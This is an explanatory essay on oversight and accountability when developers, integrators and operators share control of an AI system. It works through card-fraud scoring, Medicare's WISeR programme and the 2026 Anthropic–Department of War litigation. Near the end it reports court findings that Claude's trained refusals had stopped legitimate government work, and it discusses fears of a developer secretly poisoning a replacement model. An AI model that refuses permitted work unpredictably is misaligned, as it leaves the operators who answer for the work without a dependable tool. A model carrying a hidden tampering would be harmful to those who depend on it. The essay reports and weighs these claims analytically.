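# Human oversight and accountability when competing organisations control an AI system

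## How control of an AI decision is divided between organisations

An AI system is under divided control when the powers to change it, limit it, supply it with data, start it, stop it and inspect what it did are split between organisations. Much commercial AI now works this way. One company trains a model (the developer), another builds it into a product (the integrator), and a third uses the product to make or carry out decisions (the operator, or "deployer" in EU law). Other firms supply data or computing power. When a decision turns out wrong, each organisation can usually blame something another one did, often fairly. This makes it hard to say who could have stepped in before the harm and who should answer for it.

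### Why AI comes as a service

In the 1990s a firm typically bought software on a disk, and its copy stayed the same until someone installed a new one. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how developers then began to release software in short cycles and keep revising it after release, while computing moved into data centres that customers reach over a network. AI fits this pattern especially well because few firms have the data, expertise and machines to train an advanced model, and the rest rent one. The customer's software sends an input to the supplier, whose machines run the model and return an answer, and the supplier bills for each request. The customer never holds the model, and the supplier can retrain it, rewrite the terms of use or withdraw it while the customer's product still depends on it.

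An application may chain several such services together, and the chain can change with the data. For example, a camera service that detects a face may trigger a request to a separate company's service to identify it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that typically no single organisation controls the whole chain, and each can see only a step or two along it. They call this limit the organisation's accountability horizon.

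How much this division of control matters depends on how a firm obtained its system. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) compares systems that a firm builds in-house, systems that call another company's model, and systems that a supplier builds or adapts for a customer. A firm that built everything itself can at least try to fix its own faults. A small company selling a service that uses another company's model may be the only firm the public deals with, yet lack the power or access to fix what went wrong.

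Faults are also hard to find. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists the participants as providers of infrastructure, data and models; intermediaries; the firms that face users; and users. One model's output often becomes another's input or training data. Different inputs can lead to the same output, so an investigator cannot simply trace a wrong answer back to a unique source.

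### A card payment refused in 200 milliseconds

In an invented example, an honest customer holds her own debit card to a shop's terminal to pay €400 for a bicycle. The request travels through the card network to her bank. The bank's software passes the details to a fraud-detection vendor's product, which returns a score of 91 out of 100. The bank refuses every payment that scores above 90, so it refuses this one, 200 milliseconds after she presented the card. The vendor rents the underlying model from a developer and has adapted it to card payments using a feed of payment records from the card network.

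Real payment systems have similar layers. Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence Pro* gives banks a single score for each transaction to use when approving or declining payments. Mastercard advertises that risk scoring in the cloud takes 100 to 120 milliseconds on average. The trade publication PYMNTS reported in *Mastercard Expands Gen AI Push With Model Built for Payments* that Mastercard's newer payments model uses technology from the chip maker Nvidia and the data company Databricks.

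Control over the refusal of the bicycle payment comes down to six powers.

| Power | Who holds it in the example |
|---|---|
| Changing the model | The developer can retrain the underlying model. The vendor can adjust the layer that turns its output into a score. The bank can do neither. |
| Setting its limits | The bank chooses the cut-off of 90. The vendor determines what a score of 90 means. |
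| Supplying its data | Mostly the card network. The bank adds the account history, and the shop's terminal adds the details of the sale. |
| Starting an action | The bank, whose software sends the refusal. |
| Stopping it | The bank can suspend automatic refusals, the vendor can switch off the score, and the developer can withdraw the model. The shop can stop nothing. |
| Inspecting the records | The network has the message trail, the bank has the score and the refusal, the vendor has the inputs behind the score, and the developer has a log of what its model received. The customer sees the word "declined". |

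These powers overlap. If the vendor recalibrates its product so that payments that used to score 85 now score 92, the bank's limit becomes much stricter even though nobody at the bank changed it.

Changing the cut-off can greatly change which payments are flagged, even when the model stays the same. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017), a study by researchers at MIT and the Spanish bank BBVA, tested a fraud model on 1.85 million past payments from cards that had each suffered at least one fraud. The researchers first chose a cut-off that would catch at least 89 per cent of frauds with as few false alarms as possible, and the model flagged 53,592 honest payments. They then multiplied each payment's fraud probability by its amount, to give larger frauds more weight, and chose a new cut-off. The bank's estimated losses fell from €678,283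 to €255,066, but the number of honest payments flagged rose to 133,254, so about two and a half times as many would have been turned away.

### What each party stands to lose

The same study shows how a bank prices its two kinds of error. If the bank approves a fraudulent payment and reimburses the cardholder, it loses the full amount. If it refuses an honest payment it loses only its fee, which Wedge and colleagues put at 1.75 per cent, and they assume that half of such payments go through on a second try. For the bicycle, that means €400 against an average of €3.50. Write *p* for the probability that the payment is fraudulent. Refusing is cheaper for the bank whenever

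*p* × 400 > (1 − *p*) × 3.50

which holds for any *p* above roughly 0.9 per cent. (The amount cancels out, so the threshold is the same for a cheaper bicycle.) A bank that counted only these two costs would accept about 114 wrongful refusals to stop one fraud of the same size.

The shop, by contrast, would like the bank to approve nearly every payment. If it makes €120 on the bicycle, it loses that €120 whenever a sale falls through, while the bank covers any fraud. The vendor in this example earns a fee for each fraud it stops, so it loses a fee when it misses a fraud but loses nothing directly when a genuine customer is refused. It may even earn fees on payments refused by mistake, because a refused payment never completes and nobody can tell whether it was fraudulent without asking the cardholder.

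This exaggerates the bank's indifference, because small costs add up and customers whose payments are refused may switch to another bank's card. In the BBVA test, the bank's existing system missed 4,741 frauds, at a cost of €125,138, but raised 289,124 false alarms, which cost an estimated €319,422 in lost fees. The bank and the shop therefore both gain from a more accurate model, but they still disagree about where to set the cut-off for any given model. The shop can also lose future sales. Wedge and colleagues cite a 2015 industry report in which 32 per cent of shoppers stopped buying from a merchant altogether after a declined payment there.

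The bank does not always bear the loss from fraud, which is why the example places the bicycle sale in a shop. The US Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, published in December 2025, reports that large card-issuing banks absorbed 49.3 per cent of the 2023 debit-card losses from lost and stolen cards, more than merchants or cardholders did. For payments made without the card present, such as online purchases, merchants absorbed 65.1 per cent. If the bicycle were sold online, the merchant might bear the loss, and the bank would have less reason to be strict. Across all types of fraud, the banks' share fell from 59.8 per cent in 2011 to 28.3 per cent in 2023. Whoever writes the rules on who pays for fraud therefore also influences what each party wants from the score.

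### Chains, interactions and disputes

The refused bicycle payment is a *chain*: several organisations contribute to one system, which produces one decision.

In an *interaction*, organisations with rival interests run separate systems, and the outcome depends on both. Suppose the shop's payment software automatically resubmits a refused payment five times. The bank's fraud score rises with every repeated attempt, and after the fifth the bank blocks the card. Both systems do what their owners set them up to do. Neither firm wants to leave the customer without a working card, and neither has any authority over the other's software.

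In a *dispute*, two organisations disagree about what one system may do. Suppose the bank wants to use the fraud score to close suspicious customers' accounts, but the vendor licensed the score only for single payments and threatens to cut off the service. The facts may be clear, but the bank and the vendor still have to settle who gets to decide.

A remedy that helps in one situation can fail in another. Better records help an investigator trace a fault through a chain of organisations, but they do little to resolve a dispute when both sides already know what happened. In an interaction between organisations, even perfect records at the bank cover only the bank's side.

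### Accountability, responsibility and liability

People often use "accountable" as a term of praise, roughly meaning open and conscientious. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives a more useful definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question and judge that account, and the actor may face consequences. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, also by Bovens, calls the looser sense accountability "as a virtue" and this relation accountability "as a mechanism". An outsider can check for the mechanism much more easily than for the virtue.

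Under Bovens's definition, a vendor that posts accuracy figures on its website is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular body can question it about them. The definition also requires that the actor could face consequences, even if none are imposed. The forum need not be the actor's superior or impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to press for a remedy. In the card payment example, the bank answers to its regulator, and the vendor answers to the bank as far as their contract lets the bank ask questions. The developer may answer to the vendor but to nobody else in the example, and the customer cannot question the vendor or the developer.

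A party is responsible for an outcome if the outcome can fairly be attributed to it, morally or by role. A party is liable if it has a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Responsibility and liability often fall on the party that must give the account, but each of the three roles can fall on a different party. Suppose the vendor releases an untested update one evening, and until noon the next day the bank refuses every payment its customers try to make abroad. Suppose also that the card network has promised to compensate shops for mass wrongful refusals, regardless of who caused them. The vendor is responsible, because it could have run the test and chose not to. The regulator summons the bank, because the bank is the firm it supervises, and the bank has to explain itself and take the public criticism. The card network is liable and pays the shops.

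Public life has long had similar arrangements. Bovens describes ministers who answer to parliament for their officials' actions, and courts that hold an organisation liable without first establishing which employee did what. The forum then doesn't have to work out everyone's contribution, but it may blame someone who contributed little. After questioning, the regulator might also reject the division of roles in the Friday case. If the bank had allowed a supplier to change its refusals overnight without a trial, the bank would bear some of the responsibility.

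### Oversight before, during and after a decision

Accountability in this sense applies after the fact, although an actor that expects hard questions may behave better beforehand. Human oversight covers a longer period. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task, by monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. They add that several organisations may share the work. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to see that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out.

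Before any payment arrives, staff at the bank can set the cut-off, exempt certain payments from automatic refusal and agree on what to do if refusals surge. Nobody can step in during a decision, because 200 milliseconds is too short, but staff can watch the stream of decisions. An analyst who sees refusals triple within ten minutes can suspend them so that the next customer's payment goes through. Banks employ people for related work. Wedge and colleagues describe monitoring centres, staffed around the clock, where analysts examine the alerts that a model and a set of expert rules produce. They estimate that the whole process might cut the false-alarm rate by 5 per cent, at high cost.

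After a decision, staff can unblock a card or apologise to a customer. They can also look for patterns across thousands of decisions and have the model retrained. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, which catches single outputs, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts.

When control is divided, different firms tend to do these jobs. The bank's analyst can halt the refusals but may not know that the vendor released an update an hour earlier, while the vendor's engineer knows about the update but hears nothing from the customers. Gaube and colleagues sketch a similar split in a hospital, where a radiologist corrects a single AI-generated report, while a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. They propose writing down in advance who monitors what and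 who may intervene. When they tried this on a hiring system, they found a risk that two formally appointed overseers would each leave the job to the other.

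## Why organisations withhold information and pass on risk

Dividing up the monitoring of an AI system helps only if each organisation can find out about the risks it agreed to watch, and often it can't. A supplier may withhold what it knows or may never have looked for risks, and it has little reason to look if another firm will bear most of the loss.

### What a firm can see of its own supply chain

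Cobbe and colleagues describe an accountability horizon, beyond which a firm cannot see who does what. In the card-payment example, the bank cannot see how the developer trained the model, and the developer may not know that anyone uses its model to refuse payments. Suppliers of AI services run few checks, if any, on who their customers are and what they intend to do with the services.

This undermines the risk assessments that many AI laws and guidelines rely on. An assessor needs to know both how the developer built the system and what the operator uses it for. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases nobody knows enough about both, and that the supplier's regular updates soon make any assessment out of date. Record-keeping suffers too, because firms don't know which records to keep when they can't tell who will later demand an explanation.

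Suppliers could check their customers' identities and purposes, as banks already do, but such checks reveal only a step or two of the chain. EU law gives people a right to learn who received their personal data, but a company that doesn't know the recipients can name only their categories, which is much less useful.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulated firm, such as a bank, that uses an AI system and must answer to its regulator for the results. The paper gives three reasons why the firm may not know about a risk. A supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential, most likely for commercial reasons. The supplier may not know about it either. Or the risk may arise only when components from different suppliers interact, so that it first appears when the firm uses the system.

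A legal duty to disclose known faults would help with confidentiality. It would do nothing about a fault that nobody has found, because finding it takes testing. Faults that come from interaction take tests of the whole assembled system, which the supplier of one component usually can't run. A duty to disclose could even discourage testing, since a supplier that never looks for faults has none to report. Reed and colleagues conclude that the regulated firm should remain primarily responsible, but that regulators should take more account of what developers and integrators contribute, know and can prevent. (Microsoft, itself a large supplier, funded the research, although this conclusion would add to suppliers' duties.)

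### Mapping the chain from outside

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to reconstruct the links between AI organisations from public documents. They started with 36 developers of large models and searched month by month for news, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then extracted relationships, such as investments, partnerships and the supply of models, from the more than 13,000 documents they found. After the researchers merged duplicates and dropped rarely mentioned names, the map held 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand. Forty-five matched their sources in every field and one had the wrong status. They could no longer check the sources for the other four.

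The links can run through intermediaries. In one case ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

Links between companies are also unevenly distributed. The best-connected tenth of companies accounted for 80 per cent of established links overall, 84.6 per cent of those for AI models, 85.5 per cent for computing hardware and 71.1 per cent for data. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most links, so a fault or a change of terms at any of them could affect a very large number of customers. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but it is less certain that concentration is rising than that it is high. The top tenth's share grew after 2023, but so did another of their measures, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration score. Growth in that number normally means that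 links are spreading out.

These figures count publicly reported links, regardless of how much money was involved. The search began with large developers, which makes them look more central, and it could not find private deals. About 80 per cent of the links appeared in only one document in a given month. The bigger gap for oversight is that a press release may reveal that one firm uses another's model, but will rarely reveal who tests the model or who pays if it fails.

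### Who pays for a safeguard

Suppose a developer can test every update to its model before release. The tests cost €60,000 a year and prevent errors that would otherwise cost an average of €100,000 a year. The developer would pay for the tests alone, but it splits losses from errors equally with the operator. Testing would save the developer only €50,000 a year, so it skips the tests. Together, the two firms are €40,000 a year worse off than if it had tested.

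If the developer bears the whole loss, the tests save it 100, so it runs them. But the operator also had a safeguard. Its staff could check unusual outputs, at a cost of 45, and catch a different set of errors that would otherwise cost 100 a year. When the operator bore half the losses, these checks saved it 50, so it paid for them. Now that it bears none of the losses, the checks save it nothing, so it stops paying for them.

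| How the firms share losses | Developer tests updates | Operator checks outputs | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | No | Yes | 55 |
| Developer bears everything | Yes | No | 40 |
| Operator bears everything | No | Yes | 55 |
| Best outcome for the pair | Yes | Yes | 95 |

Moving the whole loss to the developer got the tests run but still left the pair 15 worse off. No split of the losses gets both the tests and the checks done, because the developer runs the tests only if it bears at least 60 per cent of the losses and the operator makes the checks only if it bears at least 45 per cent, which adds up to 105 per cent.

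The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears part of the cost. In Holmström's model, several people contribute effort to a joint output, nobody can observe what each one put in, and the team divides the whole output among its members. Each member works until a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to that member's own share. For the team to do as well as it can, each member would have to weigh everything the extra effort adds, including the part that goes to the others. Write *s*ᵢ for the fraction of an extra euro of output that goes to member *i*. Efficient effort requires

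*s*ᵢ = 1 for every member, while sharing out the whole output requires *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ = 1

and with two or more members both can't hold. (When a safeguard is an all-or-nothing purchase, a workable split sometimes exists. It would exist here if the operator's checks cost 35 instead of 45.)

Holmström's solution is to bring in an outsider, so that the members' shares no longer have to add up to exactly the total. A regulator could make the developer compensate the victims in full and fine the operator the same amount. Each firm would then face the full loss, so both safeguards would be worth buying, but together the firms would pay twice the cost of the harm whenever something still went wrong.

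The result depends on the developer's effort being hidden from the operator. If the operator could verify that the developer had run the tests, a contract could require them, and the split of losses would matter much less. Secrecy about testing therefore leaves faults undiscovered and also stops the operator from paying the developer to prevent them.

### How contracts move the risk

Small customers of AI services typically get a standard take-it-or-leave-it contract. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2023 that suppliers use these contracts to reserve the right to dictate how customers use the service, while disclaiming legal accountability for what happens through its use. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum similarly observed that software companies demanded strong property rights in their programs while denying responsibility for harm that defects caused. Those companies had little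 control over a program after selling it, but an AI supplier keeps control and can still disclaim responsibility for the consequences.

Cobbe and colleagues give an example from EU data-protection law, which puts the main duties on the "controller" of personal data and lighter ones on a "processor" that only follows instructions. AI suppliers typically call themselves processors in their contracts, even where they use customers' data to improve their own services, which probably makes them controllers. The EU's highest court gives the facts more weight than the label, but someone has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate.

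A usage policy is a supplier's list of forbidden or restricted uses. It can keep customers from using a model for work it does badly. It also shifts risk to customers. If a customer's product involves a listed use, the customer has broken the contract, and the supplier can suspend the service and argue that the customer should bear the loss.

A liability cap limits what the supplier pays, however large the loss. A common cap is the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. In the example above, errors cost 100 a year on average. If that average comes from a one-in-ten chance of a single failure costing 1,000, and the operator's annual fees are 120, a developer that is liable on paper for the entire loss will pay at most 120, or 12 a year on average. It will not spend 60 on tests to avoid that.

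An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a particular kind of claim. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their AI models produced. That puts the cost on the firms that chose the training data, which is consistent with the incentive model. The promises did not cover claims against customers over bad decisions made by the AI models. Customers also indemnify suppliers against claims that arise from the customers' own products.

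Limits on audit matter most for Holmström's problem, because a customer with a right to inspect test records could check whether the supplier had taken care. Suppliers can fairly refuse, since the records may expose trade secrets or other customers' data, and a firm with thousands of customers can't host thousands of inspections. The usual substitute is a certificate from an outside auditor. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their core business. Ten said they had to take third parties' compliance on blind faith, and some felt that even a site visit could not confirm it. Two, both in IT infrastructure and security, said auditors face financial pressure to sign off because the company under audit pays them. In some cases auditors discussed problems with the company before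 writing the official report. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own contacts, so it can't show how common these experiences are.

Courts may refuse to honour some of these terms, but a customer has to sue to find out.

### Whether contracts and reputation can align interests

Firms can change the incentives that a split of losses gives them. In the example, the operator could pay the developer 20 towards the tests. The developer would then spend 40 to save 50, the operator would spend 20 to save 50, and together they would gain the full 40. Reputation can also make the tests worthwhile for the developer, without any payment, if skipping them would cost it more than another 10 a year in lost future sales. A developer with thousands of business customers could lose a lot of sales after a release that is widely known to be faulty.

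This is a serious argument, and it probably explains why suppliers test their products as much as they do. But a side payment works only if the operator can verify the tests. Otherwise the developer can take the 20 and skip them. Reputation works only if customers can trace a failure to the developer and switch to another supplier. Long supply chains make failures harder to trace, and a concentrated market leaves customers fewer alternatives. So the argument is much stronger for a large customer that can negotiate audit rights than for a small one, and stronger for a spectacular failure than for a slight rise in wrong decisions that nobody notices.

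The US government is about as large as customers get, and one of its programmes offers a test.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare is the US public health insurance for older people and some people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial in six states called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud and waste, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors must either request approval before treatment or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Private technology companies carry out the reviews, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

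The vendors' pay comes from money that Medicare doesn't spend. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a vendor may earn a payment when it refuses a request that fails Medicare's coverage rules. To calculate the payment, CMS takes the average regional spending on that service and applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the vendor's quality score. The vendor earns nothing for approving a request but still bears the cost of the review. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* reports that CMS reimburses the contractors that normally process Medicare claims for their review costs, so they don't profit from a refusal.

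CMS added several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The vendor pays for every resubmission, gets at most one payment per patient for a given service, and loses that payment if the doctor or patient gets the refusal reversed. CMS also audits decisions and can cut a vendor's pay, demand a corrective plan or end its participation.

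The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and published about 1,000 pages of them. It argues that the payment formula rewards refusals and that the quality adjustment is too weak to prevent this, because a low score cuts payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. A vendor that loses 10 per cent of its pay for inaccuracy still earns more if wrongful refusals raise its number of paid refusals by more than about 11 per cent. That calculation leaves out reversals and the threat of dismissal, so the vendor's actual gain depends heavily on how many wrongful refusals doctors and patients challenge. EFF also doubts that clinicians will be an independent check, since research has found that AI recommendations often sway the people who review them, and outsiders know little about the AI systems the vendors use.

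In the first three months, two vendors alone refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong.

CMS replies in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that wrongful refusals are likely to lose a vendor money, because the vendor must pay for each resubmission and forfeits its fee after a successful appeal. It also points out that the coverage rules have not changed, that the programme excludes emergency care, and that unnecessary procedures harm patients too. It says the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible.

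CMS did use its powers, sending warning letters to four of the six vendors between January and March 2026, Hanson reported. It told Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit for an initial decision was three. It questioned Virtix's pattern of refusals and threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, which had missed an extended deadline for its online portal. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Few customers of an AI supplier could demand answers like this, but the public saw the letters only because EFF had gone to court.

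In the Ohio case, according to EFF, the supplier, Innovaccer, warned its customer, CMS, about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished, partly because there had been no time for end-to-end testing with doctors and hospitals. CMS kept the launch date anyway. Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which would have earned it no fees for refusals, so vendor greed doesn't easily explain the case. Reed and colleagues trace this kind of risk to the interaction of components.

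Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous". Hanson cites an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, which found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously received within about two weeks. Hospitals are not neutral, because they lose income when treatment stalls, but CMS's own letters confirm serious backlogs.

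The first results measure how much care patients received. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises a study that compared health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received 15 per cent fewer steroid injections than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted services. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) adds that use of services outside the programme did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. However, the records cover all patients, not only those on Medicare.

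The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed. Backlogs were also worst in those months, so part of the drop may have been treatment that was only delayed. The savings may also be modest. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicted a small effect in the first year, because the vast majority of spending on the targeted services goes on skin substitutes for wounds, and rising prices have driven most of that spending's growth.

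Hannah Neprash, who led the study of the six states, said the researchers can't yet tell whether the care that patients missed was wasteful or necessary. Figures on refusals, appeals and reversals for each vendor would help, as would the results of CMS's first audit. Thirty-one House Democrats asked the agency for this information and complained that it had not yet released comprehensive data, Becker's reported in *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

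## Who decides what a shared system may do

CMS could demand explanations from its vendors because nobody disputed its right to set the programme's rules. In 2026 the US Department of War (as the Department of Defense now calls itself) and Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, disagreed over who had the right to set the rules for the military's use of Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses, while the Department wanted to decide for itself within the law. Two federal courts have since ruled on the dispute and reached opposite results.

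### The quarrel over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department has had dedicated versions, called Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Anthropic's terms for the Department were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

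In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Department, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

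Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Both expected Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months while the Department switched to other suppliers. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

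Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under one of those laws go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 27 August, Lin struck down the designation under the other law, the ban on contractors, and most agencies' orders to drop Claude. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation it was reviewing, two to one.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

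The Department's original case relied on a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In a declaration of 17 March, he called such interference reasonably likely.

The court record shows that once Anthropic hands a model over to the Department or its main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Department test before anyone may use it. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Anthropic also cannot technically enforce the two contractual bans.

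This evidence came from Anthropic's executives, who had an obvious interest in it. But the government offered nothing to contradict it, and Michael's next declaration, a week later, omitted the claim. By the summer the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

The Department could start Claude, stop it and inspect what it did, while Anthropic could change only the next version. This was almost the reverse of an ordinary cloud service, where the supplier keeps control of the model.

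The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a replacement model and the Department might not notice. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers called AI models too enormous and opaque to evaluate like a piece of hardware. Lin replied that the government had no evidence that its testing would miss such tampering, and that the government controlled when any new model went into use. The worry has some basis, because tests only sample a model's behaviour. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

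### Why the two courts disagreed

The wording of the two laws is part of the answer. Congress passed the law that Lin considered after growing worried about attacks through foreign-made components. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts and hacking, and held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term.

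The 2018 law before the appeals court is broader. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes it as covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. That wording could cover a company with no hostile intent much more easily.

The courts also reviewed different government actions. Lin reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which the government admitted no statute authorised. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Anthropic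 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The courts also disagreed about motive, which the wording of the laws can't explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment. She pointed to Hegseth's complaints about the company's "arrogance", and to an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the Department formally labelled the company a security risk, saying they were "very close" to a deal. The D.C. Circuit found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same quarrel, so it's hard to see how both accounts of his motive could be right.

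Lin and the appeals court also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, since nobody had shown an emergency. The appeals court thought that prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision afterwards were enough. The Department reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

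The D.C. Circuit gave much more weight than Lin did to the restrictions built into the model. The majority noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that these refusals had stopped work for government users more than once. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation that was already under way. It held that all this left the Department unsure whether Claude would do what was needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A model can do that without any action by its developer, so the finding that Anthropic has no off switch does not resolve the majority's concern.

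Lin looked at what seem to be some of the same incidents and found little of concern. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and there was no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. As for the overseas operation, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use. Anthropic took no action, and Amodei told the Department that he had no objection.

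The evidence that Claude Gov would fail in combat is thin on the record as Lin describes it. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Department had enough support for its judgment about a risk, so the evidence didn't need to be strong.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Clearinghouse, she and the majority disagreed over whether Anthropic fits the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. There is a reasonable case that it doesn't, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret such a catch-all in light of the items before it. On that reading, a refusal that the supplier announces in advance doesn't seem to fit. In its petition for a rehearing, filed on 13 October, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of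 bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also calls the ruling troubling for contractors, though CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court.

The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and the work its contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling protects most of Anthropic's other business with the government and contractors.

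### The operator's argument

The courts were deciding what two statutes allow. Who *should* have the last word is a separate question, and the Department's answer goes roughly like this:

1. The Department answers for military operations.
2. Whoever answers for an operation must control the tools it depends on.
3. A supplier that can refuse lawful uses takes away part of that control, without answering for the result.
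4. So the supplier should have no power to refuse lawful uses.

The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view, writing that "the President and the Secretary of War" must balance the competing risks (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

In principle, the Department is accountable for its operations, because Congress can question its leaders and voters can remove the president. Accountability is weakest for secret surveillance, one of the two uses that Anthropic wanted to bar, because the people affected may never find out and so can't complain to anyone.

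The claim that answering for an operation requires control of the tools is plausible, but it doesn't fully support the Department's position. A commander can answer for an airlift even though the aircraft can't carry every load, as long as the commander knows beforehand what it will carry and is free to choose a different one. A ban that both sides understood when they signed the contract meets those conditions, while a model that might refuse at an unpredictable moment does not.

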